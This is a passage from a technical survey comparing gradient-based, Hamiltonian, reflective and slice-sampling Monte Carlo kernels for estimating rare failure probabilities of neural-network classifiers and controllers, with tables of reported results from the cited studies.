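| MNIST | 0.085 | 0.54 | 2,700 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.043 | 0.43 | 10,700 | 42 |
| ImageNet | 0.006 | 0.23 | 520,000 | 155 |

Papers on gradient-based sampling often cite the d^(1/3) law, as Cheng and Doostan do for problems with 100 or more inputs. This comparison overstates the gradient's advantage, because pCN without a score test has no dimension penalty. The theorem also assumes independent coordinates, one smooth density shared by all of them, and a chain that starts in equilibrium. Splitting meets the last assumption fairly well, since resampled particles start close to their target, but a network's score satisfies neither of the other two.

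Dawson and colleagues adapt a 2019 result of Ma and colleagues that does not need the independence assumption and starts the chain from a particular Gaussian distribution instead of from equilibrium. Suppose the gradient of the cost changes by at most K per unit of distance, and the prior's log-density curves downwards at a rate of at least m outside some ball. If m > K, the Langevin chain comes within ε of its target in roughly d² log(1/ε) moves. This count omits a factor that grows exponentially with the squared radius of the ball, and that factor accounts for the difficulty caused by separate failure regions.

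A standard Gaussian has m = 1, and the softened penalty multiplies the score's curvature by β. The condition therefore requires the score's curvature to be below 1/β, a bound that shrinks as β rises.

Each candidate requires a forward pass for the score and a backward pass for the gradient. A backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, so a Langevin move takes about as much computation as three pCN moves. It must also keep the network's intermediate activations in memory, which reduces the number of particles that can move in parallel. At the hard 10⁻¹⁰ level, pCN needs about 200 moves on a linear score, so a gradient-based kernel must achieve the same result in fewer than about 65 moves to be worth using.

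### Kinks, saturated outputs and flat scores

For short steps between two inputs that both fall short of failure, the logarithm of the acceptance ratio is approximately

β[h(z) − h(x) − ½(∇h(x) + ∇h(z))·(z − x)].

The bracket compares the true change in the score with the change predicted from the average of the two gradients. For a smooth score, the prediction error depends on the third derivative and shrinks like the cube of the step, which is why s³ appears in the Langevin formula.

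A network with ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero, is linear within each of very many small regions, and its gradient jumps at their borders. Inside one region the prediction is exact. If the path crosses a border where the slope along it changes by J, the error can reach β × J × |z − x|/2, which shrinks only in proportion to the step. The sampler remains correct, because the kinks have zero volume and the Metropolis rule corrects for the error, but the d^(1/3) law no longer follows. A large network may have so many slight kinks that its score looks smooth over the length of a step. Measuring the acceptance rate at several step sizes would show whether it does.

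Saturation is a bigger problem. With two classes and a score computed from probabilities, an input whose raw network outputs (logits) favour the correct class by a margin u has the score −tanh(u/2). The score is −0.99933 at u = 8 and −0.99991 at u = 10, where its gradient, relative to that of the margin, is 5,500 times weaker than at the decision boundary. To favour the input at u = 8 noticeably over the one at u = 10, β must be in the thousands, and the drift would then be enormous near the boundary. The difference of the logits defines the same failures, and using it as the score avoids the problem because its gradient does not fade. With two classes, the choice of score makes no difference for hard levels, since both scores rank the inputs identically.

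The tanh weight is designed to saturate, so a failure can have at most e^(2ℓ) times the weight of a safe input. At p = 10⁻¹⁰, an even split between failures and safe inputs therefore requires ℓ of at least 11.5.

Where the score is flat, for instance because the network rounds its input first, the gradient is zero and the move becomes plain pCN with three times the computation. Very steep scores are riskier because the drift (1 − ρ)β∇h(x) can move the candidate far past the region where the gradient was informative, and the chain then rejects almost every candidate until the step shrinks.

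### Robot failures with and without gradients

*RADIUM* directly compares Langevin and random-walk moves in systems with neural networks. The inputs are uncertain features of a robot's surroundings, such as wind or the behaviour of other cars, and failure means a cost J above a threshold J*. The program alternates between sampling failures of the current control policy and sampling repaired policies that can handle those failures. Both samplers start from a prior and raise a strength τ, which plays the role of β, from 0 to nearly 1. Dawson and colleagues ran the program with both random-walk Metropolis and MALA, which becomes the random walk when the gradient is zero.

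Three groups of tasks had no camera: robots searching for hidden robots, drones keeping formation in an uncertain wind, and a power grid with failing lines. The uncertain inputs had between 20 and 1,280 dimensions. On these tasks, the gradient version produced policies with lower failure rates and costs. Across the whole study, Dawson and colleagues report that differentiable simulation gave up to ten times lower cost and took as few as half as many iterations.

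The other tasks included a camera in the control loop. A car had to overtake on a highway or cross an intersection, a drone had to fly through obstacles, and a gripper had to pick up a box or a mug. The uncertain inputs had only 4 to 30 dimensions, although the policies had between 64,000 and 266,000 parameters. Ordinary gradient-based adversarial training did no better on these tasks than a gradient-free competitor. Both versions of *RADIUM* reached low failure rates, and the gradient version was better on only some tasks. Dawson and colleagues suspect that the renderer is the cause, because the image changes abruptly when one object moves behind another, which makes the gradient erratic. They credit the Metropolis step with rejecting the large jumps that such gradients cause.

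They also timed one simulation with and without the gradient.

| Task | Without gradient (s) | With gradient (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, 57 buses | 0.0107 | 0.0136 | 1.3 |
| Search, 12 robots against 20 | 0.0046 | 0.0107 | 2.3 |
| Highway | 0.70 | 1.72 | 2.5 |
| Intersection | 2.22 | 6.65 | 3.0 |
| Drone, static obstacles | 0.39 | 1.77 | 4.5 |
| Grasping | 0.0045 | 0.0049 | 1.1 |

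All methods were given the same number of samples, but their running times were not equalized. On the driving and drone tasks, halving the number of iterations would not make up for the slower simulations. The gradient version also had "quenching" rounds that the random-walk version lacked, so the difference between the two is not due to the gradient alone.

The study provides little evidence about the accuracy of probability estimates. It scores each method by how often the repaired policy fails in 1,000 random tests, and its program never multiplies stage weights into an estimate of p. The failures are also not very rare. In the hardware demonstration, the original highway policy failed in 4.4% of simulations and the repaired one in 0.6%. The finding that carries over to splitting is that gradients helped in high-dimensional problems with smooth simulators and added little in problems with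 a few dozen inputs and a renderer in between.

### Langevin particles that share their covariance

Every particle in the methods above moves on its own, with equal noise in all directions. Chakraborty and colleagues let the population set the shape of the noise. In affine invariant Langevin dynamics, each of N particles follows

dx = [C ∇ log π(x) + ((d + 1)/N)(x − x̄)] dt + √2 C^(1/2) dW,

where x̄ and C are the current mean and covariance of the population and W is Brownian motion. Multiplying by C makes the particles take long steps in directions where the population is wide and short ones where it is narrow. The second term compensates for the fact that C itself depends on the particle. Stretching or tilting the input space leaves the behaviour unchanged, which is the meaning of "affine invariant".

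Their target has the density π0(x) exp(−V(x)²/(2R)), so a small R corresponds to a large β. The convergence theory requires two continuous derivatives, but the squared shortfall has only one at the threshold. So they multiply V by a smooth ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as the shortfall grows from 0 to a small width δ. The ramp doesn't change where the penalty is zero. They prove that, for any fixed δ, the target converges in total variation to π0 restricted to failures as R shrinks to zero. Their proof assumes a score with two continuous derivatives, which ReLU networks don't have, but this convergence needs only a continuous score.

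Finding failures with this method is easier than estimating their probability. Chakraborty and colleagues first try the identity p = Z × (share of failures) and estimate Z from the final population alone, as one over the mean of exp(V²/(2R)). This estimate is unstable because a few particles that stray far from failure dominate the mean. In the linear example, with the linear penalty at β = 7, the relative variance of the corresponding mean is about 6 × 10²⁰/N, compared with 8.8/N for the seven stage weights. The stages go from broad distributions to narrow ones, so no weight exceeds 1, while the weights for the single backward jump have no practical limit.

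The dynamics also lack a Metropolis step, so finite time steps distort the population slightly, and the identity holds only for exact samples. For these reasons, Chakraborty and colleagues use the particles only to build a proposal for importance sampling. They fit one or two Gaussians to the population, draw new inputs from the fitted distribution q, and average π0(x)/q(x) over all the draws, counting the ratio as zero for inputs that do not fail. Errors in the population make the estimate less efficient but do not bias it, provided q covers the whole failure region.

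They tested this in two dimensions and on a model of three interacting vortices. A population of 100 was enough for a good proposal. In the rarest case, 10⁸ crude draws produced no failures, and the method gave an estimate near 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The reference value for that case is an average of larger runs of the same method, so the estimate's agreement with it shows consistency more than accuracy. A consensus-based particle method did about equally well on the same problem.

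Images require many more particles. The noise only reaches directions in which the particles already differ, and the convergence proof requires N > d + 1, which means at least 786 particles for MNIST and more than 150,000 for ImageNet. A gradient-free variant estimates the slope from how inputs and scores vary together across the population. It would suit a black-box network, but there is no proof that it is exactly invariant.

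Cheng and Doostan estimate the constant Z differently. They define the soft weight with a cheap surrogate model, estimate Z by running the surrogate on M draws from π0, and run the expensive model only on Langevin samples from the softened target. The product of the surrogate and expensive-model averages is unbiased if the Langevin samples are exact. But the surrogate average can still miss rare failures. With ℓ = 11.5 and a saturated tanh, half of Z comes from failures of probability 10⁻¹⁰, which the M draws will miss unless M is at least comparable to 10¹⁰. Stage weights would solve this too. Eshra, Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht (2024), in *A direct importance sampling-based framework for rare event uncertainty quantification*, likewise sample an unnormalised target, using Hamiltonian and preconditioned Langevin moves, and then apply importance sampling.

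### Estimators that use a classifier's gradients

*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* applied the general idea to neural networks in 2023. It criticized earlier rare-event methods for treating classifiers as black boxes. It proposed an estimator of failure probabilities that uses the network's gradients, and described the estimator as highly efficient.

Later work moved towards importance sampling. A key result of Tit's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation*, is an algorithm that makes importance sampling more widely applicable to differentiable classifiers. In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) locate the region worth sampling with adversarial attacks, which search for a small input change that makes the network err. They compare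 the method with older importance sampling and with first- and second-order reliability methods from engineering, which approximate the failure boundary near its most likely point by a flat or quadratic surface. They report accurate estimates for a variety of models on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

They also concede that the method depends on the attack and cannot handle data of ImageNet's dimension. An attack that misses the most likely failures would put the proposal in the wrong place. High dimension is a problem for importance sampling in general, because small errors in the proposal multiply across coordinates. If the standard deviation of a Gaussian proposal is 5% too large in every direction, the effective sample size falls by a factor of 30 on MNIST and about 600,000 on CIFAR-10. A proposal that only shifts the Gaussian and keeps its known covariance avoids this loss, but it fits well only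 where the boundary is nearly flat. Splitting needs no global fit, and Tit and colleagues ran it on ImageNet with pCN moves in 2021.

Millard, Murphy and colleagues (2025) apply gradient-based particle samplers to a network's weights in *Utilising Gradient-Based Proposals Within Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*. They train networks in which only some of the parameters are random, and report a lower loss than the previous best method. Their target is a smooth posterior, so they have no threshold to soften.

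## Hamiltonian moves and reflection at the threshold

A Langevin move draws new noise at every step, so its steps point in largely unrelated directions. After k steps, a particle has typically moved about √k step lengths. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws one random velocity and follows a smooth path for k steps, which can carry the particle k step lengths. Duane and colleagues devised the method in 1987 for particle physics, and Neal brought it into statistics in 1993.

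### A random velocity and a path of constant energy

Think of the input x as a ball rolling over a landscape of height −log π(x), where the likeliest inputs lie lowest. Give the ball a velocity v with independent standard Gaussian components. Its energy is

H(x, v) = −log π(x) + |v|²/2,

and the density exp(−H) is π(x) times the Gaussian density of v, up to a constant. A sampler for the pair (x, v) therefore also samples x from π. Between draws of v, the ball follows the laws of motion

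dx/dτ = v, dv/dτ = ∇log π(x).

Along this path, H changes at the rate −∇log π(x)·v + v·∇log π(x) = 0, so the start and the end have the same joint density. The motion also preserves volume, and it retraces its path if the velocity is reversed at the end. These properties make the move reversible without any rejections.

For most distributions a computer can only approximate the path. The usual scheme is called leapfrog:

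1. Draw v from the standard Gaussian.
2. Change the velocity by half a step, v ← v + (ε/2)∇log π(x).
3. Move the position by a full step, x ← x + εv.
4. Change the velocity by another half step, using the gradient at the new position.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 as often as desired, then accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(H(start) − H(end))). Otherwise stay at the start.

Leapfrog exactly preserves volume and reversibility, but it changes the energy slightly, and the accept-reject step corrects for this. A single leapfrog step ends at x + (ε²/2)∇log π(x) + εv, which is the Langevin proposal with s = ε.

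### For Gaussian inputs the path gives pCN

When π is the standard Gaussian, ∇log π(x) = −x. The motion is that of a weight on a spring, and its exact solution is

x(τ) = x cos τ + v sin τ.

Since v is a fresh Gaussian vector, stopping at time τ gives the pCN proposal with ρ = cos τ. At τ = π/2, the new input is v itself, an independent draw. As with Langevin moves, a hard level adds nothing to the gradient, so it does not change the path, and the move is rejected only if its end point fails the score test.

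*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (Wang, Broccardo and Song, 2017) presents this move as one of two variants and calls it analogous to the conditional sampling of Papaioannou and colleagues. Any advantage over pCN has to come from using the score's gradient or from doing something better than rejecting proposals that fall short of the level.

On a linear score, the best pCN step is τ ≈ 2.38/L, or 0.37 at the 10⁻¹⁰ level, while a quarter turn is 1.57. The sampler therefore draws several new directions per quarter turn, so the particle wanders. Wang and colleagues describe a remedy that mixes the old velocity with a new one, v ← αv + √(1 − α²) ξ, and reverses the velocity after a rejection. With short steps on an unrestricted two-dimensional Gaussian, α = 0.5 explored better than α = 0. In subset simulation the effect of mixing was inconclusive,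 and they ran their tests with α = 0.

A likely reason is that, just above a high linear level L, the pull towards the origin acts on the score like gravity of strength L. A particle moving upwards from the level at speed 1 falls back to it after a time of about 2/L, well before completing a quarter turn. Rejection then reverses the particle's velocity, so it retraces its path.

### Mirroring the velocity at the level

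Reflection lets the particle continue instead. When the path reaches the level, the sampler computes the unit normal n = ∇h/|∇h| at the crossing point and replaces the velocity by

v′ = v − 2(v·n)n.

This flips the velocity's component along n and leaves the rest unchanged. For n = (1, 0), the velocity (−0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.8, 0.6). The speed stays the same, so the energy does too.

The move is reversible if the same path, run backwards, reflects at the same point off the same plane. The sampler must therefore locate every crossing exactly and compute the normal there. This includes crossings where the path drops below the level and returns between two checks.

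On a linear score, exact reflection would be very effective. A bounce changes only the velocity along x₁, so after a quarter turn every other coordinate is an independent draw. Particles hit the level at an average rate equal to the density of x₁ there, φ(L)/Φ(−L) ≈ L, times the average downward speed, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4. A quarter turn therefore involves about 4 bounces at the 10⁻¹⁰ level and 9 at the 10⁻⁵⁰ level. Tuned pCN needs about 200 moves at the first level and 1,000 at the second to bring the other coordinates' correlation with their starting values down to 5%. Even if each bounce took as much computation as ten forward passes, reflection would need only about 40 passes at the first level and 90 at the second.

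Reflection refreshes the score itself less well. After each bounce off the threshold, the particle returns to the same peak score until the sampler redraws its velocity. In the limit of many bounces, the scores before and after a trajectory have a correlation of 2/3, however long the trajectory is. One pCN move with c = 1 does nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.72. Reflection is fast in the coordinates where pCN is slow, so a sampler could alternate the two, since both leave the conditional distribution invariant.

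### Hamiltonian subset simulation

Wang and colleagues tested both ways of handling the level. The rejecting variant is pCN with an adaptive τ, which starts at π/4 and is adjusted to target an acceptance rate between 30% and 50%. The bouncing variant first computes the ordinary end point. If that falls below the level, the program searches for the crossing, reflects the velocity once and follows the path for the remaining time. If the particle still ends below the level, it returns to its starting point.

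The two available search methods were Newton's method, which uses the gradient of the score, and the secant method, which does not. The secant method instead takes the line between its last two trial points as the normal. That line runs along the path, so this "reflection" nearly reverses the particle's velocity and sends it back the way it came.

The comparison method was component-wise Metropolis with uniform proposals of up to ±1 per coordinate. Wang and colleagues did not run conditional sampling separately, so the rejecting variant serves as a proxy for it. Every run used 1,000 particles per level and kept a tenth of them, and each result summarises 500 runs.

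The table covers two scores in 100 dimensions. The first is linear, with a failure probability of 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The second has the narrow failure region described earlier, with κ = 10 and a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. The columns for a 10% error assume that the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations.

| Method | Linear: coefficient of variation | Linear: evaluations for a 10% error | Narrow: coefficient of variation | Narrow: evaluations for a 10% error |
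|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component-wise Metropolis | 0.68 | 405,000 | 0.81 | 356,000 |
| Rejecting (pCN) | 0.52 | 234,000 | 0.56 | 171,000 |
| Bouncing, Newton | 0.37 | 510,000 | 0.31 | 190,000 |
| Bouncing, secant | 0.39 | 726,000 | 0.38 | 405,000 |
| Bouncing, crossing known exactly | 0.35 | 107,000 | – | – |

Bouncing made each run more accurate, but on the linear score the search for the crossing took over four times as many evaluations, which more than cancelled the gain. These counts also exclude the gradients used by Newton's method. Bouncing beat pCN, by a factor of about two, only when there was a formula for the crossing time. Wang and colleagues conclude that bouncing is unattractive for general problems but useful when a simple surrogate supplies such a formula. Their design allows only one bounce per move, so it does not test the full potential of reflection.

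The secant version had nearly the same accuracy on the linear score as the version using the true normal, which suggests that much of the benefit there came from having a second attempt rather than from reflecting in the right plane. The true normal helped more in the narrow region.

The ranking was similar for an oscillator shaken by an earthquake with 200 random inputs. At the rarest threshold, pCN had a coefficient of variation of 0.42 and component-wise Metropolis 0.58, both with 6,400 evaluations. The secant version reached 0.32 with about 29,700 evaluations.

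Wang and colleagues also varied the dimension of the linear problem, at a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵. As expected for a linear score, the coefficient of variation barely changed between 100 and 1,000 dimensions, staying at 0.33 to 0.35 for pCN and 0.39 to 0.40 for component-wise Metropolis.

A numerical search finds the crossing only approximately, so the bouncing variant is not exactly reversible. Any resulting bias was small in these tests. At the lowest probability, the average estimates were within about 2% of the true value, which is close to the sampling error of 500 runs. The linear score is an easy case, though, because the normal to its threshold surface is the same everywhere.

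### Inputs that are not Gaussian, and learned dynamics

If π0 is not Gaussian and cannot easily be transformed to Gaussian coordinates, the sampler has to use leapfrog. With a hard level, the leapfrog steps need only the gradient of log π0, and the sampler calls the network only once, for the score test at the end. Wang and colleagues tried this on a two-dimensional, banana-shaped distribution with failures in both tails. The Hamiltonian variants gave accurate estimates down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Metropolis with a fixed proposal gave no meaningful results for the two rarest cases.

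Even ∇log π0 can take a lot of computation. For example, if the inputs follow a Bayesian posterior, each gradient may require running a large simulation. *Reliability Analysis of Complex Systems using Subset Simulations with Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Thaler, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2024) replaces these gradients with a trained network. A Hamiltonian neural network, which Greydanus and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns the energy as a function of position and momentum, and the derivatives of that energy give the motion. Because the motion comes from a single energy function, the learned energy stays nearly constant over long paths, which keeps the acceptance rate high.

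Thaler and colleagues report that their trained networks computed trajectories more than 20 times faster. The full model has to run only once per move, for the final accept-reject decision. They also warn that the gradients can become inaccurate in low-probability regions of complex, high-dimensional distributions, and propose ways to improve the predictions there. Splitting moves its particles into these regions, and typical training trajectories contain few examples from them. An inaccurate gradient doesn't bias the result as long as the approximate steps remain reversible and volume-preserving, but it lowers the acceptance rate, so the chain may hardly move.

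For image noise with a known Gaussian or uniform distribution, learned dynamics save almost no computation because the exact path already takes very little to compute. They also don't reduce the number of proposals rejected for missing the current threshold.

### Bouncing off a point outside

Much of the experience with reflection comes from nested sampling, a Bayesian method for computing normalising constants. It climbs a rising threshold in much the same way as the Last Particle algorithm. Its best-known reflective sampler, Galilean Monte Carlo, avoids searching for the crossing. For a distribution that is uniform above the level, one step works as follows:

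1. Try the point x + εv, and go there if it is above the level.
2. If not, compute the normal at this outside point, mirror the velocity to v′ and take another step from there. If the result is above the level, go there and continue with v′.
3. If that fails too, stay at x and reverse the velocity.

The step is reversible even though the normal is not taken at the boundary, because the reverse path bounces off the same outside point. *Resonances in reflective Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Kroupa, Csányi and Handley, 2025) proves that the uniform distribution is invariant. For Gaussian inputs, arcs of the exact path can replace the straight steps.

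These samplers mix slowly. Users had already found that the error grows with dimension and that the samplers did not seem to work beyond a few tens of dimensions. *Resonances* traces this to several mechanisms.

The particle bounces only after it has passed the boundary, so the second step may not bring it back inside. The *dynesty* paper (2019), which describes a nested sampling package, also points this out. Larger steps overshoot further and fail more often.

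Most of the volume of a high-dimensional cube lies near its corners, where mirroring one component of the velocity is often not enough to keep the particle inside. The particle then reverses and moves back and forth along a line. In a 100-dimensional cube of side 2, nearly all bounces failed once the step exceeded about 0.08 per coordinate, and this limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d. In 784 dimensions it would be about 0.5% of the cube's width, no larger than the best step of the random walk in a box. The level surface of a ReLU network also consists of pieces that meet at edges, but nobody seems to have measured how often particles get stuck at those edges.

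**Bounces that leave the score unchanged.** On a flat or spherical boundary, the two half-moves of a bounce are mirror images, so the particle ends exactly as far from the boundary as it started. In high dimensions, a random velocity also points almost entirely along the boundary. When Kroupa and colleagues simulated a ball in 2,000 dimensions with steps of about a quarter of its radius, every particle stayed at its starting radius for the whole trajectory.

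Copies of one seed tend to bunch together in high dimensions. They start from the same point at nearly equal speeds, so they spread out as a thin shell and then gather again on the opposite side. In 100 dimensions, the distance between 1,000 such particles and the uniform distribution repeatedly fell and rose. Adding noise to the velocity damped these oscillations, but in the cube, more noise eventually slowed the mixing because it kept increasing the speed, which caused more failed bounces.

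In nested sampling, the particles end up too close to the boundary and the normalising constant comes out too small. Splitting would likewise underestimate the failure probability if the scores lay too close to the current level, because the next level would rise too little and the run would need more levels.

### Reflective samplers against slice sampling

*Nested Slice Sampling* (Yallup, Kroupa and Handley, 2026) compared three reflective samplers with slice sampling, which moves to a random point on a line through the current input and uses no gradients. The first was Galilean Monte Carlo. The second was a 2019 variant that takes the normal at the last point inside and checks additional points to stay reversible. They describe the third, reflective slice sampling, as rejecting the entire trajectory and drawing a new velocity when a bounce fails. In *dynesty*, that name is a synonym for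 Galilean Monte Carlo.

The task was to compute a known normalising constant in 2, 4, 10, 30, 100 and 300 dimensions with 1,000 particles. The target ranged from a single Gaussian peak to a function with very many peaks.

| Sampler | Gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slice sampling | none | correct in all dimensions tested |
| Galilean, 2019 variant | inside the boundary | too low above about 30 dimensions, but by less than the original |
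| Galilean | outside the boundary | too low above about 30 dimensions |
| Reflective slice sampling | outside the boundary | wrong from 4 dimensions |

The errors occurred even with a single peak, so separate regions cannot fully explain them. Yallup and colleagues attribute the errors to the excess of particles near the boundary. The smaller error of the 2019 variant is consistent with this explanation, since its trajectories never leave the region.

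The early failure of reflective slice sampling may have another cause. The paper's pseudocode keeps the steps made before a failed bounce, although the text says that the sampler rejects the entire trajectory. Keeping those steps and drawing a new velocity breaks invariance. For example, if a particle walks along a row of cells and picks a new direction at random whenever it hits an end wall, in the long run it occupies each end cell one and a half times as often as an inner cell. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the sampler would have concentrated particles near the boundary even with unlimited moves.

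Slice sampling also needed many moves to be accurate. The tests used a default of 25 new directions per dimension for each replacement, or 7,500 in 300 dimensions. The same rule would give 19,600 for an MNIST image, and each direction takes several network calls. The comparison therefore shows that the reflective samplers were less reliable even with long chains, but it does not show that slice sampling would be practical on images.

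### Neural bridge sampling

The other way to improve on pCN is to let the score's gradient bend the path. Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, do this with a softened threshold, using the linear penalty βV(x) and the stages described earlier. At each stage they apply T Hamiltonian moves to every particle. For Gaussian inputs, a move from x is:

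1. Draw a velocity v. If x falls short of failure, add (ε/2)β∇h(x) to v.
2. Follow the exact Gaussian path for a time ε, which gives x′ = x cos ε + v sin ε and v′ = v cos ε − x sin ε.
3. If x′ falls short of failure, add (ε/2)β∇h(x′) to v′.
4. Accept x′ with probability min(1, exp(H(x, v) − H(x′, v′))), where H uses the original v and the final v′.

With β = 0, this step is pCN. Otherwise the gradient shifts the candidate by (ε/2) sin(ε) β∇h(x), compared with (1 − cos ε)β∇h(x) for the Crank–Nicolson version of the Langevin proposal. For small ε, both are close to ε²β∇h(x)/2. Since the sampler draws a new velocity after each step, it behaves like a Langevin sampler and lacks the long, smooth paths that distinguish Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

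At each stage, the method also trains a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network, to map the particles to a standard Gaussian distribution. The moves then take place in the mapped space, where a complicated population has a simpler distribution. The method estimates the ratios Z(βk+1)/Z(βk) by bridge sampling, which combines samples from both neighbouring stages, and the mapping improves these estimates too.

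Sinha and colleagues compared the full method with adaptive multilevel splitting, crude sampling and a version of the method without the flow. For each problem, all methods had the same budget, which ranged from 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls across problems. The table gives the mean squared relative error over ten trials, except in the racing rows, which include only the variance.

| Problem | Inputs | Failure probability | Crude | Splitting | Gradient, no flow | Gradient and flow |
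|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic score | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Rocket 1 | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2 | 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Racing, first agent | 24 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Racing, second agent | 24 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

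In the mountain car problem, a small neural network drives a car up a hill. Formal verification had proved that the network succeeds from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. With a slight random starting speed, it can fail, and the failures form a very irregular region. Both splitting and the gradient version without the flow did worse than crude sampling on this problem. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to poor mixing.

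With ten trials and roughly normal errors, two entries could easily differ by a factor of up to about 4 by chance. Splitting and the gradient version without the flow differ by less than that on all six problems, and splitting had the smaller error on two of them. Adding the flow reduced the error by a factor of about 4 or more on five of the six.

These comparisons do not show how much the Hamiltonian kernel contributes, because no version combines the same sequence of soft weights with plain pCN or random-walk moves. Going from splitting to the gradient version changes the kernel, but it also replaces hard levels with soft weights and changes the estimator. Adding the flow changes both the moves and the estimates of the ratios.

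Counting simulator calls also favours the gradient methods, because a call that returns both the score and its gradient counts as one. On a neural network, the gradient roughly triples the computation, so splitting could have made about three times as many calls with the same computation. The renderer in the racing problems supplied no gradient, so Sinha and colleagues used the gradient of a surrogate fitted to earlier scores.

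## Slice, ensemble and learned moves

A step size that suits most particles can be far too large for one in a narrow part of the region above the level. Some kernels avoid this by searching for a suitable step size at every move, and others use the positions of the other particles to set it. Several of these kernels come from nested sampling, the Bayesian method whose reflective kernels appeared in the previous section.

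### Nested sampling climbs the same ladder

Nested sampling computes the average of a model's likelihood over the prior. It removes the k lowest-likelihood particles out of m, replaces them with copies of survivors, and moves the copies under the prior restricted to likelihoods above the new threshold. With π0 as the prior and the score h in place of the likelihood, this restricted prior is πL, so a kernel built for nested sampling works unchanged in splitting. The prior mass above the threshold, which nested sampling tracks to weight its samples, is π0(h > L), and at L = 0 it is the failure probability. With k = 1, the procedure is the Last Particle algorithm with a different stopping rule.

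Yallup and colleagues usually remove a tenth of the particles at a time, whereas subset simulation with ρ = 0.1 removes nine tenths. On a credit-scoring regression with 25 coefficients, removing 900 of 1,000 particles at a time cut likelihood evaluations from 20.5 million to 8.6 million but raised the estimated error of the log constant from 0.24 to 0.47. Halving that error would take about four times as many particles. Removing fewer at a time was therefore more accurate for the same number of evaluations, partly because their method moves only the replaced particles. The estimated error doesn't include any error from poor mixing.

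### Slice sampling along a random line

Their kernel is hit-and-run slice sampling. From a particle x above the level, one move works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction v, and a height u uniformly between 0 and π0(x). The slice consists of all points on the line through x along v where π0 exceeds u and the score exceeds L.
2. Step out: lay an interval of width w at random over x, and extend each end by w until it lies outside the slice.
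3. Shrink: draw a point uniformly from the interval and go there if it lies in the slice. Otherwise cut the interval at that point, keep the part that contains x, and draw again.

The search always ends, because x itself is in the slice. Points where π0 is too low fail without a network call.

If the slice is a single piece of length ℓ, the expected number of evaluations is

ℓ/w + 1 + 2(1 + ℓ/w) log(1 + w/ℓ).

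This is two more than in the formula of Yallup and colleagues, which counts the extensions but not the final check at each end that finds it outside the slice. The minimum is 4.7 evaluations, at w = 1.36ℓ. An interval ten times too narrow raises the count to 10.5, but one ten times too wide raises it only to 6.8, because each failed draw cuts off much of the excess. In tests with 10, 50 and 100 dimensions, the kernel needed about 5 evaluations per move.

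They also compared kernels on a mixture of five Gaussian peaks in 10 dimensions, where the true log constant is −46.05. "Soft" means a sequence of softened distributions, as in the section on Langevin moves.

| Kernel | Hard thresholds | Soft weights |
|---|---|---|
| Slice sampling | −45.97 ± 0.11 | −46.07 ± 0.05 |
| Random walk | −46.09 ± 0.44 | −47.93 ± 1.33 |

Only the random walk with soft weights had large errors, so changing either the kernel or the sequence removed most of the error. In 20 dimensions, its average error was 7.9, a factor of about 2,600, and its estimates were consistently too low. Slice sampling with hard thresholds had an average error of 0.35.

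Line moves mix slowly on images because each move changes only one direction out of d. Even without a score test, a move multiplies the correlation with the starting point by 1 − 1/d, so bringing that correlation down to 5% on an MNIST image takes about 2,350 moves. At two network calls per move, that is 4,700 calls, compared with about 200 for tuned pCN on a linear score at the 10⁻¹⁰ level. Running the kernel directly in a box would be even slower, because a random line hits a wall after shifting each pixel by only about 1/d of the width.

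*Nested Slice Sampling* uses d moves per replacement by default, where d is the number of dimensions, so an ImageNet photograph needs 150,528 moves. Yallup and colleagues expect that problems with more than about 1,000 dimensions may need other kernels, such as gradient-guided ones.

### Searching the pCN ellipse

For Gaussian inputs there is a better curve to search than a line. As the previous section showed, pCN proposes x cos θ + ξ sin θ, with a fresh Gaussian vector ξ and a fixed angle θ. As θ goes round the full circle, these points trace an ellipse through x. The elliptical slice sampling of Murray, Adams and MacKay searches this ellipse for a point above the level:

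1. Draw ξ, then draw θ uniformly from the full circle. Run the network on x cos θ + ξ sin θ, and go there if the score exceeds L.
2. If not, cut the circle at θ. The remaining angles run from θ − 2π to θ, with x at angle 0 between them.
3. Draw a new angle uniformly from this range and run the network there. Go to that point if its score exceeds L. Otherwise move the nearer end of the range, on the same side of 0, to the failed angle and repeat this step.

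Rotating the pair (x, ξ) by any angle leaves its joint Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the move needs no density test. It never ends in rejection, because the range of angles shrinks toward x until a point is accepted.

Suppose the points above the level form a single arc of length ℓ. Solving the same recursion as for the line gives an average of

2 log(2π/ℓ) + ℓ/(2π)

network calls. Halving the arc adds only about 1.4 calls, so a particle in a very narrow pocket still moves, whereas pCN with a fixed step could reject there for hundreds of moves.

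On a linear score, the accepted angle is uniform over an arc whose length is proportional to 1/L, and its mean square is about 2/L². The other coordinates' correlation with their starting values therefore falls roughly as exp(−t/L²) after t moves. With tuned pCN, the correlation falls more slowly, as exp(−0.66t/L²), but each move needs only one network call.

| Probability above the level | Calls per elliptical move | Moves until correlation is 5% | Total calls | Total calls, tuned pCN |
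|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.4 | 135 | 730 | 200 |
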